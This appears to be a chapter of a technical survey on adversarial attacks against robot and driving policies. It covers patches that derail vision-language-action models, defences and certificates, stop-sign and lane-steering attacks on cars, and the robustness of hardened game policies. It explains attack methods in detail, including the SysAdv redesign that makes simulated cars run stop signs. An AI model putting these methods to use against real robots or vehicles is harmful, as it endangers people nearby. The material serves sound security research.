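The network gives each image square an attention weight, which sets how much that square contributes. It scores each square and converts the scores to weights with a softmax, the function used earlier to turn Q-values into probabilities. The weights add up to 1, so a patch that attracts more attention leaves less for the rest of the image. Suppose an image has 100 squares with equal scores, and a patch covers five of them. If the patch raises the scores of those five by 4, their share of the attention goes from 5 to 74 per cent, leaving 26 per cent for the gripper, the target object and the rest of the scene.

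A patch on the table stays there for the whole task, so it can affect every decision the robot makes while the patch is in view. Zhang and colleagues examined OpenVLA's attention at four points during an attacked task and found it concentrated on the patch each time. The resulting errors also accumulate from step to step.

The VLA policies in these experiments learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The results are still relevant to policies trained by reward, because the attacker targets a finished network that maps images to actions under either training method, and errors accumulate in the same way. The two methods are also being combined, as in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes training VLA models further by reinforcement learning. But the success rates may differ, because a policy trained by reward gets practice at recovering from its own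 mistakes, while one trained on good demonstrations may rarely see a mistake.

### A textured ball and other tests on real arms

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put their pattern on a ball with a 3 cm radius. They attacked two VLA models, RDT and π0, using only the models' outputs. Their method changes all 49,152 colour values of the texture at once, each randomly up or down. It runs the task with these changes and again with the opposite changes, then adjusts the texture towards whichever did more harm. Each update therefore takes two runs, however many pixels the texture has. Optimising the texture took about a week on one data-centre graphics processor.

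They then 3D-printed the ball and placed it in front of a two-armed Aloha robot. The table gives success rates with and without the ball.

| Task | RDT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grabbing a roller | 55% → 23% | 76% → 36% |
| Adjusting a bottle | 65% → 28% | 72% → 35% |
| Picking up two bottles | 28% → 10% | 45% → 20% |
| Placing a burger and fries | 38% → 15% | 62% → 28% |
| Pressing a stapler | 30% → 12% | 46% → 23% |

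On the roller task, RDT's success rate fell by 32 percentage points on the real robot and 39 in simulation, so the real ball had 82 per cent of the simulated effect. For π0 the figure was 83 per cent. However, the robot was also less reliable in reality than in simulation when there was no ball. RDT failed 58 per cent of the tasks it would otherwise have completed on the real robot and 54 per cent in simulation, so by this measure the attack was no weaker in reality.

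Yang and colleagues don't state how many real trials they ran. They also didn't test a plain ball, but a variant of their attack gives some idea of the effect it might have. In simple simulated scenes, a texture optimised only to make the arm's movements jerky lowered RDT's success by 8 points, while the full attack lowered it by 32. The ball's presence alone therefore probably explains only a small part of the drop in success.

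An attacker may also have little time to watch the robot. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, optimised their patch using only the start of a run, usually the first 40 frames of a simulated task that could last between 220 and 520 steps. They placed it where the model's attention was highest, then optimised it to shift attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to make the arm's path curve sharply. With 40 frames, the patch made 72 to 90 per cent of simulated episodes fail, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 46 to 62 per cent for three earlier patch attacks given the same frames. Wang and colleagues report that their patch also reduced success on physical robots.

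Other patches force one particular movement. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. While a Franka arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket, they moved a printed patch into view, and the arm stopped. It continued when they took the patch away and stopped again when they put it back. They demonstrated this on one task and gave no success rate for the real arm.

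Some patches are much less effective on real robots than in simulation. According to *RECLAIM* (2026), an earlier patch attack caused up to 100 per cent of tasks to fail in simulation but succeeded in a little over 43 per cent of real trials.

### One patch against five policies

In all these attacks, the attacker designed the pattern using the victim or a close copy of it. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues optimised a patch on a single policy, FastWAM, and tested it unchanged on four others. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which both choose actions and predict how the scene will change. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are VLA models.

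The patch is a 25 cm square that lies under an object the robot has to move. Liu and colleagues optimised it to change FastWAM's internal activity just before it outputs a movement, without aiming for any particular wrong movement. They simulated how the patch would look from both of the robot's cameras, including which parts other objects would hide.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, for one version of the patch. Each rate covers 400 episodes. The random patch also lay under the object, and the last column gives the success rate for the most harmful of three other patch positions on the table.

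| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Optimised patch, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 81.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 74.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 50.5% |

The patch harmed two of the unseen policies nearly as much as it harmed FastWAM, and it harmed π0 more. But its position mattered a great deal. When placed away from the object, it harmed FastWAM less than a random patch under the object did.

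Liu and colleagues could also choose which object the robot would mishandle. In six tasks with two objects to move, they put the patch under the second object. The robot succeeded in only 7 of 300 episodes, and in 90 per cent of the failures it handled the first object correctly. Printed copies of the patch also disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for those trials.

### Damage that remains when the patch is gone

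A robot that notices a patch might look away or ask someone to remove it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested whether the robot could then finish its task. They attacked the OpenVLA-OFT policy in simulation and removed the patch about two seconds after it first clearly altered the robot's movements. The policy then continued with a clear view and the same number of remaining steps as in an undisturbed run.

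A robot might fail after such an attack simply because it has moved too far off course. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the patch in some runs with movement errors of the same size. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task, for two groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Disturbance before the clear view | Long tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 36% | 39% |
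| Errors of the same size, in one fixed direction | 87% | 85% |
| Errors of the same size, in changing directions | 90% | 93% |
| Random patch | 96% | 93% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause of the lasting damage, and neither the size of the errors nor their steady direction explains it. Every failure came from running out of steps and no object left the workspace, so the damage was not physically irreversible. Some robots might have finished with more time. The result is consistent with Han and colleagues' demonstration, in which the arm resumed its work, because a patch that freezes an arm leaves it close to where it was.

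Delay made recovery less likely. Wu and colleagues trained a version of the policy to act correctly with the patch still in view. This version completed 47 per cent of the long tasks when it took over after one chunk (0.4 seconds), but only 21 per cent when it took over after five. Ordinary training on attacked images gave almost the same results, so reacting quickly mattered more than the choice between these methods.

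### Retraining the part that sees

Adversarial training of the whole policy takes so much data and computing for models of this size that *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) calls it practically prohibitive. A less demanding option is to retrain only the visual encoder, the part of the network that turns images into tokens. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trains the encoder to produce similar tokens for the same image with and without a patch.

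Zhang and colleagues' defence, SARF, also trains the model to attend to the right parts of the image. An unaltered copy of the model receives the clean image, while the encoder being retrained receives a disturbed version and learns to reproduce the copy's attention weights for the tokens that determine the movement. Two further penalties keep the encoder's other features close to the original model's. The finished network is the same size as before, so the defence doesn't slow the robot down.

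They tested it on a real PiPER arm with a printed patch, running 100 trials of each task per condition.

| Task | No patch | Patch, no defence | Patch, earlier defence | Patch, SARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79% | 32% | 51% | 74% |
| Open a drawer | 71% | 23% | 42% | 63% |
| Stack objects | 66% | 14% | 29% | 58% |

Every column reports results for the same printed patch, so the real trials don't show how well SARF would work against a patch designed to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues made such a patch in simulation, and the defended model failed 29 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 100 per cent for the undefended model under attack and 23 per cent with no patch. But they optimised it with the same attack objective as before, which relies mainly on capturing attention. An attack that worked differently might do better against SARF, which is built to stabilise attention.

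Other defences clean the image before the policy acts on it. *RECLAIM* tries different ways of removing the suspicious area and uses the robot's own policy to judge which is best, so it needs no separately trained detector.

### A guarantee for patches of limited size

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, offer a certificate that holds whatever the patch looks like. Their program has a set of masks, each of which blanks out one square of the image. The masks overlap so that at least one of them will completely hide any patch up to a given size. For example, masks 75 pixels wide at intervals of 38 pixels can hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide. At each decision, the program works as follows:

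1. It blanks out one square and records the policy's movements.
2. It keeps that mask, adds each mask in the set in turn, and records the movements again.
3. If no added mask changes the movements by more than a set tolerance, the robot carries out the movements from step 1. Otherwise the program starts again with a different first mask.

The program doesn't locate the patch, but one of the added masks must have hidden it. The movements computed with that mask can't depend on the patch. The accepted movements are close to them, so the patch can have only a limited influence on what the robot does.

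As with the certificates for single actions described earlier, the robot's movements can be consistent without being good. If a mask hides the cup, the robot may reliably miss it. The guarantee also holds only if the patch stays within the size limit in the image. A printed patch looks larger as a wrist camera approaches, so one that starts within the limit may later exceed it.

A looser tolerance would certify more episodes but guarantee less about each one. Lu and colleagues set the tolerance from undisturbed episodes, and their main setting allows up to half of those episodes to go without a certificate. Checking also takes a lot of computation. With an 8-by-8 grid of masks, accepting a single decision requires about 65 runs of the policy.

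In simulation, the four defended VLA models completed between 84 and 94 per cent of tasks under patch attacks, on average. Lu and colleagues also tested a real arm on one pick-and-place task, with ten trials per condition. The robot succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with the patch, and six times with both the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes had a certificate for every decision. Two extra successes in ten trials could easily be chance, so the evidence that the defence works on real hardware is weak, though the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on these trials.

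### How realistic the tests are

The small number of trials seriously weakens CertVLA's real-world result but matters less for Zhang and colleagues' attack. With 100 trials, a success rate of 79 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points, far less than the 47-point fall they measured on the pick-and-place task. More trials on the same table would make the figures more precise but would not show what happens in a different room. The real-robot tests used a few tabletop tasks, and the experimenters could put the patch where the camera would see it clearly. In a busy workplace, people and objects would sometimes block the view, and someone might pick up the patch.

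Most of the real-robot results also lack a random patch for comparison, which matters because covering part of a scene can itself cause failures. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a random patch raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23 to 50 per cent, about a third of the increase that the optimised patch caused. Random patches affect newer models less. For π0, the random patch raised the failure rate only from 14 to 19 per cent.

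The attacks differ widely in what the attacker must know about the model. Zhang and colleagues' attack uses the victim's attention weights and gradients, and Wang and colleagues also let the attacker use information from inside the model. Such access is plausible if the robot runs published weights, but less so if it runs a company's private model. Han and colleagues' black-box attack needs only the predicted movements, but it makes about 200,000 queries, which would take nearly 23 hours at OpenVLA-OFT's rate of 2.5 chunks per second. The attacker would also have to send images of their choice to the policy, which someone standing near the robot can't do.

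Attacks that carry over from public models need the least access. Liu and colleagues used no information from the four victims, and *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) requires even less access. Many VLA models are built from a public vision-language model, which was trained on images and text and has never controlled a robot. Patches optimised entirely on that earlier model reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and UniVLA well below those with a random or blank patch. Keeping a robot's final weights secret therefore gives limited protection if the model it was built from is public.

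Almost all these experiments measure harm by whether the robot completes its task. An arm that stops safely and one that knocks over a glass both count as failures, so a fall in the success rate from 79 to 32 per cent doesn't show how dangerous the patch is.

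## Attacks on driving perception and their effect on the whole vehicle

Most attacks on driving systems target the network that finds signs, lane markings and people in camera images. Researchers usually report component-level success, such as the share of frames in which that network misses a stop sign. Other road users care about the system-level effect, such as whether the car runs the stop sign. Several programs process the network's output before the car brakes, so the network's mistake may not change how the car brakes.

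### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and its camera takes 20 frames per second. A typical system deals with the sign in four steps:

1. A detector examines each frame separately and marks anything that looks like a stop sign.
2. A tracker links these marks from frame to frame. With the settings of Apollo, a driving system from Baidu, it accepts a sign after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. During shorter gaps it estimates where the sign should be.
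3. A planner uses the tracked sign to choose a path and speed that end at the stop line.
4. A controller works out how hard to brake.

To make the tracker drop the sign, an attack must hide the sign in six consecutive frames, during which the car travels four metres. If the attack hides the sign in a random 10 per cent of frames, the chance that it succeeds in any given six consecutive frames is one in a million. The chance is only 1.6 per cent if it hides the sign in half of all frames, but 69 per cent if it hides the sign in 94 per cent of them.

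The misses also have to come early enough. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs $v^2/2a = 13.4^2/12 \approx 15$ metres to stop from 30 mph. If it hasn't started braking by the time it is 15 metres from the line, it will cross the line even if the detector recognises the sign perfectly from then on.

### Stop-sign attacks that caused no violations

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested three published stop-sign attacks on a whole driving system: RP2 (robust physical perturbations), SIB and FTE. RP2 is best known for making a stop sign read as a speed-limit sign (*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)*, 2025), but the version in these tests hides the sign from a detector, as do SIB and FTE. Attackers optimise all three over random transformations, as they do the printed patches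 used against robots.

Wang and colleagues printed the attacked signs at full size and filmed them from the road, from 45 to 4 metres away. They ran the detectors on the films and recorded how often each one missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections at those rates. The car had a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller of the type used in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

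The five pairings of attack and detector hid the sign in 5 to 71 per cent of frames, averaged over distance. The car never ran the sign in ten trials of each pairing at each speed (25, 30 and 35 mph). The table gives detection rates for two of the pairings.

| Distance | YOLO v2, clean sign | YOLO v2, RP2 | YOLO v3, clean sign | YOLO v3, SIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% | 100% | 94% |
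| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% | 100% | 90% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0% | 80% | 38% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0–12% | 0% |

The last column shows why SIB failed. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and YOLO v3 still detected the attacked sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to brake.

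RP2 failed for the simpler reason that it hardly affected detection at any distance that mattered. Its 71 per cent success rate is an average over all nine bands, and beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 doesn't detect a clean sign either. Scored in the same way, a clean sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66 per cent. The attack added only 5 percentage points, all of them from the last 10 metres.

### Attacks redesigned around the braking distance

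In the same paper, Wang and colleagues respond to their finding with SysAdv, a method that makes two changes to existing attacks to adapt them to the whole car.

The first concerns the sign's size in the image. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. As a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small in many frames and large in only a few, with the number of frames at each size proportional to $1/s^2$. Earlier attacks gave every size equal weight during optimisation, whereas SysAdv weights each size by $1/s^2$, so a sign 40 pixels wide counts four times as much as one 80 pixels wide.

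The second change restricts the range of sizes. SysAdv leaves out signs closer than the braking distance, where hiding them is pointless, and signs so far away that the detector would miss them anyway.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
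| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

With both changes, violations rose on average from zero to about 70 per cent. The first change alone raised them to 20 per cent, and the second alone to 28 per cent. The 10 per cent in the fourth row also required an extra adjustment to the pattern, without which the car stopped every time.

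Ranking these attacks by their success against the detector alone would have put some of them in the wrong order. The original RP2 hid the sign in 71 per cent of frames but caused no violations at 25 mph. The redesigned FTE hid it from YOLO v5 in only 62 per cent of frames, yet the car ran the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph. At the distances that matter for braking, RP2 hid the sign in 33 per cent of frames and the redesigned FTE in 57 per cent.

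### What the simulations assumed

The finding of no violations depends on hard braking. Wang and colleagues also tested the original FTE attack at 35 mph with other settings. When the car could brake at 6 m/s², it always stopped. When they limited braking to 3.4 m/s², it failed to stop in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another driving system. Stopping from 35 mph at that rate takes 36 metres, and at that distance YOLO v5 often misses even a clean sign. Wang and colleagues give no clean-sign results for these settings, so the attack may not have caused all the violations.

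The results for clean signs are also inconsistent. The SysAdv comparison leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, and Wang and colleagues explain that they included only cases with no violations when the sign was clean. But their first set of results lists no clean-sign violations at any speed. Some violations would be unsurprising, since stopping from 35 mph takes 20 metres even with hard braking and YOLO v2 detects nothing beyond that distance.

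Deleting detections at random probably favours the car. Whatever hides a sign in one frame, such as glare or an awkward angle, is likely to hide it in the next, and clustered misses are more likely to produce six in a row, even at the same average rate. Other simplifications favour the attacker. The simulated car had only a camera, while a real one might also use a map or a laser scanner, and the attacker knew the detector's weights.

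The result also doesn't extend to everything a detector looks for. Wang and colleagues tested an older attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian from the detector. Without any redesign, it led to collisions in 47 per cent of runs on average, and in every run at 30 and 35 mph with YOLO v2. SysAdv raised the average to 82 per cent.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

Researchers can't inspect the software in most cars on sale, so they develop an attack against a public detector and test whether it also works on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success of this kind, with altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system on the road.

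A broader test gave a very different result. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They put RP2, SIB and FTE stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, using two public detectors to generate separate versions of each attack. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, with three drives for each.

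In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. The two exceptions, one RP2 and one SIB pattern, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three drives. Neither attack hid the speed-limit sign from that car. In its original paper, FTE fooled a commercial car, but it fooled none of these four.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were keeping signs in memory. To test this, they placed a sign in view of each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Trackers typically drop an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

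Such a memory makes a sign much harder to hide and a fake sign easier to plant, because the car needs to recognise a sign only once during the whole approach. But memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had one.

The tests also made it unusually hard for attacks that hide signs to succeed. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed a car takes over 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph, so it has far more chances to recognise the sign. They judged success by whether the sign appeared on the dashboard, without measuring whether the car braked.

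Fake signs have worked better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make patterns that resemble logos or street art but that detectors classify as signs. Only 21 per cent of people surveyed mistook the stop-sign pattern for a real stop sign. In two commercial cars, similar patterns made a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign appear on the display in 97 per cent of drives.

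Ma and colleagues also measured braking, though only in simulation. Their fake stop sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while three patterns made with older methods caused none. They attribute the difference mainly to how far away a detector can recognise each pattern. In outdoor tests, that distance was up to 30 metres for the new pattern but only about 15 for one of the older ones, which gives a car little time to react.

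### Patches that steer a car out of its lane

Steering leaves more room for small errors to add up. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) targets OpenPilot's lane centring, which finds the lane lines in each frame and steers along the middle. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering angle can change, so even if one attacked frame results in a command for a very sharp turn, the car moves sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph before the next frame arrives.

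An attack therefore has to work on many frames in a row, and each success turns the car slightly, which changes the part of the road shown in the next frame. Sato and colleagues included this feedback when they optimised their patches. In each round, they calculated how the car would move, then shifted and rotated recorded camera frames to match. The finished patch looks like a stretch of repaired road with pale stains and leaves the real lane lines visible.

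The attack was tested on 40 recorded drives, steering the car left and right in each. An attack counted as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. At least 97.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. Patches 36 metres long always succeeded when their optimisation accounted for the car's movement, compared with half the time when they were optimised on a single frame with random shifts. For 12-metre patches, the rates were 66 per cent and zero.

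Sato and colleagues then tested whether the errors in lane detection would lead to a crash. In a full driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions. They also drove a Toyota Camry at 28 mph towards cardboard boxes beside its lane. It hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none without it. The automatic emergency braking never activated, and the collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average less than half a second before impact. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane lines.

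In the Camry tests, the researchers fed the false lane lines directly into the software rather than putting a patch on the road. They tested a printed patch only on a model road at one-twelfth scale, where it produced a steering command of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 they had predicted. Both parts of the attack worked separately, but the researchers never tested them together on a full-size car. They describe an earlier experiment by the Chinese company Tencent in which white stickers made a real Tesla follow a false lane on a stretch of road that had no real lane lines.

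A driver or a separate safety system might still prevent the crash. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, added emergency braking and simulated drivers to a newer version of OpenPilot. They imitated the effect of patches by falsifying the network's outputs. Emergency braking helped much more when it had its own sensor, because otherwise an attack on the camera could disable it too. Attacks on steering remained hard to stop, though very alert drivers prevented more of the accidents.

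### Driving models without a separate detector

Some driving systems use a single network to turn camera images into steering and speed, so they have no tracker to compensate for a missed sign. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019) tested two such models in simulation, one trained to imitate human drivers and the other trained by reinforcement learning with the A3C method.

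Researchers painted one or two black lines on a simulated road, trying many positions and angles to find the pattern that changed the steering most over all the frames in which it was visible. Some patterns made the cars leave the road or crash. Right turns were by far the most vulnerable, and straight roads the least. In the imitation model, lines painted on a right turn produced internal activity like that caused by a barrier common in left turns, which may explain why the car swung left. The reinforcement-learning model made more driving errors under attack than the imitation model, but it also drove worse in unfamiliar settings without an attack.

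Newer models remain vulnerable, and choosing the right measure remains a problem. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against four planners, which output the path a car should take. On one recorded drive, an optimised patch doubled two planners' collision rates from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent. This may mean only four collisions instead of two, because all the reported collision rates for this drive are multiples of one-twelfth. A random patch had an attack success rate of 100 per cent against one planner without changing its collision rate.

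An attacker who can respond to the car's movements has an advantage over one who prints a fixed pattern. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack called JackZebra, in which the attacker drives in front of the victim and displays patches on a screen on the back of the attacker's car. The attacker chooses each patch based on where the victim is and where the attacker wants it to go next, to lead it to a chosen destination without breaking traffic rules. JackZebra often succeeded against two end-to-end driving models.

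### Small vehicles with a compromised system

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tests attacks on small robots that follow a track at walking pace, because full-size cars are expensive and dangerous to attack. The main measurements come from one four-wheeled model, in which a network picks a target point on the road ahead and a controller steers towards it. Each attack had ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack.

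| Attack | Average steering deviation | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.27 | 21% |
| PGD | 0.42 | 69% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | none |
| Dropped frames | 0.08 | 75% |
| Replaced steering command | 0.72 | 0.3% |

Every attack except the projector one assumes the adversary has already broken into the vehicle's software. Replacing the steering command had the largest effect and needed almost no computing. PGD had to compute each perturbation on the robot, which slowed the system severely. But the slowdown probably explains little of the steering error, because dropping frames reduced the frame rate even more and hardly affected steering.

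The perturbations were also large. The fast gradient sign attack could change each pixel by about 57 of 255 grey levels, compared with one or two in many of the attacks on game-playing policies. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure lane departures or collisions. Their results show that attacks can disturb the steering of a real robot, but the robot might correct a deviation of 0.27 before it reached the edge of the track.

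### When component-level success predicts the outcome

For cars that remember signs, Wang and colleagues propose a way to estimate the system-level effect from the detector's errors. Suppose the approach to a sign contains $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to memorise what it sees, and an attack succeeds with probability $x$ in each. The chances of hiding a real sign and planting a fake one are then

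$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

If $x$ is 50 per cent and there are five periods, the attacker has a 3 per cent chance of hiding a sign and a 97 per cent chance of planting one. By an estimate based on rates measured at different distances from printed signs, SIB's success at hiding a stop sign falls from 87 per cent of frames to 45 per cent of approaches, and FTE's falls from 48 to 5 per cent. SIB succeeded in a smaller share of frames when planting a fake stop sign than when hiding a real one, but the fake sign would succeed on 88 per cent of approaches.

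These estimates treat the periods as independent, so they are too low for a hiding attack whose successes cluster. If an attack either works for a whole approach or fails for all of it, its chance of hiding the sign is $x$, however long the approach is.

An average over all distances is therefore a poor predictor of what a car will do. For a hidden stop sign, a better measure is how often the attack makes the detector miss the sign continuously until the car can no longer stop in time. For a fake sign, a better measure is the distance at which the car first recognises it. Lane centring has no comparable moment of decision, so the test has to let the car move and give the detector the images the camera would capture next. Even these measures can overstate the danger if a second sensor or an alert driver intervenes.

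Tests on full-size cars have rarely measured how an attack affects the car's driving. Tencent's stickers changed how a Tesla steered, but the later tests of printed signs on commercial cars recorded only what appeared on the display.

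## Whether resistance to attacks carries over to ordinary disturbances

Most robots and vehicles will never be attacked, but all of them face ordinary disturbances such as glare, sensor noise, worn joints and uneven ground. Many researchers hope that training a policy against attacks also prepares it for these. An adversary looks for the most harmful change within a set limit, so a policy that withstands that change should also withstand every milder one.

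### What the budget covers

The reasoning is sound for disturbances inside the budget. As before, $B(s)$ is the set of observations that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. Suppose a natural disturbance $n$ always produces an observation $n(s)$ that belongs to $B(s)$. Then the adversary could have chosen it too, so

$$\text{return under } n \;\ge\; \min_{\nu}\; \text{return under } \nu$$

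where $\nu$ ranges over all permitted adversaries.

Many ordinary disturbances lie far outside the attack budget. Hardened Atari policies typically train with an $L_\infty$ limit of one grey level out of 255, so brightening the picture by 20 levels changes pixels by 20 times that limit. Shifting the picture by one pixel exceeds the limit by much more, although a person would hardly notice. If the ball in Pong is 150 levels brighter than the background, the shift brightens the pixels along one edge of the ball by 150 levels and darkens those along the opposite edge by the same amount.

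Training with a limit of 150 levels wouldn't help, because the adversary could then darken the whole ball until it matched the background, and no policy can return a ball it can't see. A norm measures how much the pixels change, regardless of whether the picture still shows the same scene.

### Rotated, blurred and brightened games

Korkmaz's 2023 paper tested ordinary DQN-type policies on five Atari games with six changes that require no knowledge of the policy:

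- **Brightness and contrast:** each pixel value $p$ becomes $\alpha p + \beta$.
- **Blur:** each pixel takes the median value of the 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 square around it.
- **Rotation:** the picture turns by between 1.4 and 5 degrees.
- **Shift:** the picture moves by one or two pixels horizontally, vertically or both.
- **Perspective:** the corners of the picture move by up to three pixels.
- **Compression:** the picture acquires the blocky patterns that JPEG files show.

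The table gives each change's impact score, where 1 means the policy did as badly as possible. The crafted attack is the one described earlier, which looks for the smallest change to the top-ranked action.

| Change | BankHeist | James Bond | Pong | Riverraid | Time Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted attack | 0.982 | 0.451 | 0.995 | 0.928 | 0.567 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.913 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.663 |
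| Blur | 0.979 | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.589 |
| Rotation | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.581 |
| Shift | 0.985 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.623 |
| Compression | 0.980 | 0.884 | 0.962 | 0.803 | 0.578 |
| Perspective | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.624 |

The natural change had the higher impact in 24 of the 30 comparisons, but most of the differences are too small to matter. In BankHeist and Pong every score is above 0.96, and in Time Pilot the standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.27. The crafted attack doesn't plan ahead, so a learned attacker might do more harm. Still, the table shows that simple changes can ruin an ordinary policy about as thoroughly as this attack.

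Korkmaz also measured how different each altered picture would look to a person, using a score computed from the internal activity of an image-recognition network. By this score, the natural change altered the picture less than the crafted attack did in 27 of the 30 cases.

Some of the changes are nevertheless drastic. In Riverraid, Korkmaz multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which turns everything below 115 black and everything above 220 white on a scale from 0 to 255. A 3-by-3 median filter removes any bright speck that fills fewer than five of the nine pixels, which could include the ball in a shrunken Pong frame. The settings also differ from game to game, so they are examples of harmful changes, not a sample of what a camera would normally encounter.

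### Hardened policies under the same changes

Korkmaz then applied the same settings to two kinds of hardened policy, SA-DDQN (the Q-learning version of SA-Reg) and RADIAL, in two of the games.

| Change | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
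| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This table doesn't support Korkmaz's conclusion that hardened policies are less robust than ordinary ones. Of the 36 scores, 32 are at least 0.95, so nearly every policy collapsed, leaving little to compare. The other four all belong to hardened policies that did better than the ordinary one. Under blur in BankHeist, SA-DDQN lost almost nothing while the ordinary policy lost nearly everything. The result that most clearly supports Korkmaz's conclusion is compression in Pong, where the ordinary policy scored 0.962 and both hardened ones 1.000, a difference of less than two points in the final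 score.

The table shows that hardening a policy against tiny perturbations does not protect it in general. SA-DDQN and RADIAL both failed completely when the image shifted by a pixel or two.

Korkmaz also varied the strength of the changes, and this test gives better evidence that hardening can do harm. Adding between 3.1 and 20 grey levels of brightness had an impact close to 1 on a hardened policy and a negligible impact on an ordinary one. The hardened policy collapsed at a brightness change only slightly larger than the one-level changes such policies typically train against. For the results in the table, Korkmaz added 40 levels and raised the contrast, which defeated nearly every policy and would have hidden this difference. Korkmaz reports a similar pattern for contrast, rotation and compression across a wide range of strengths.

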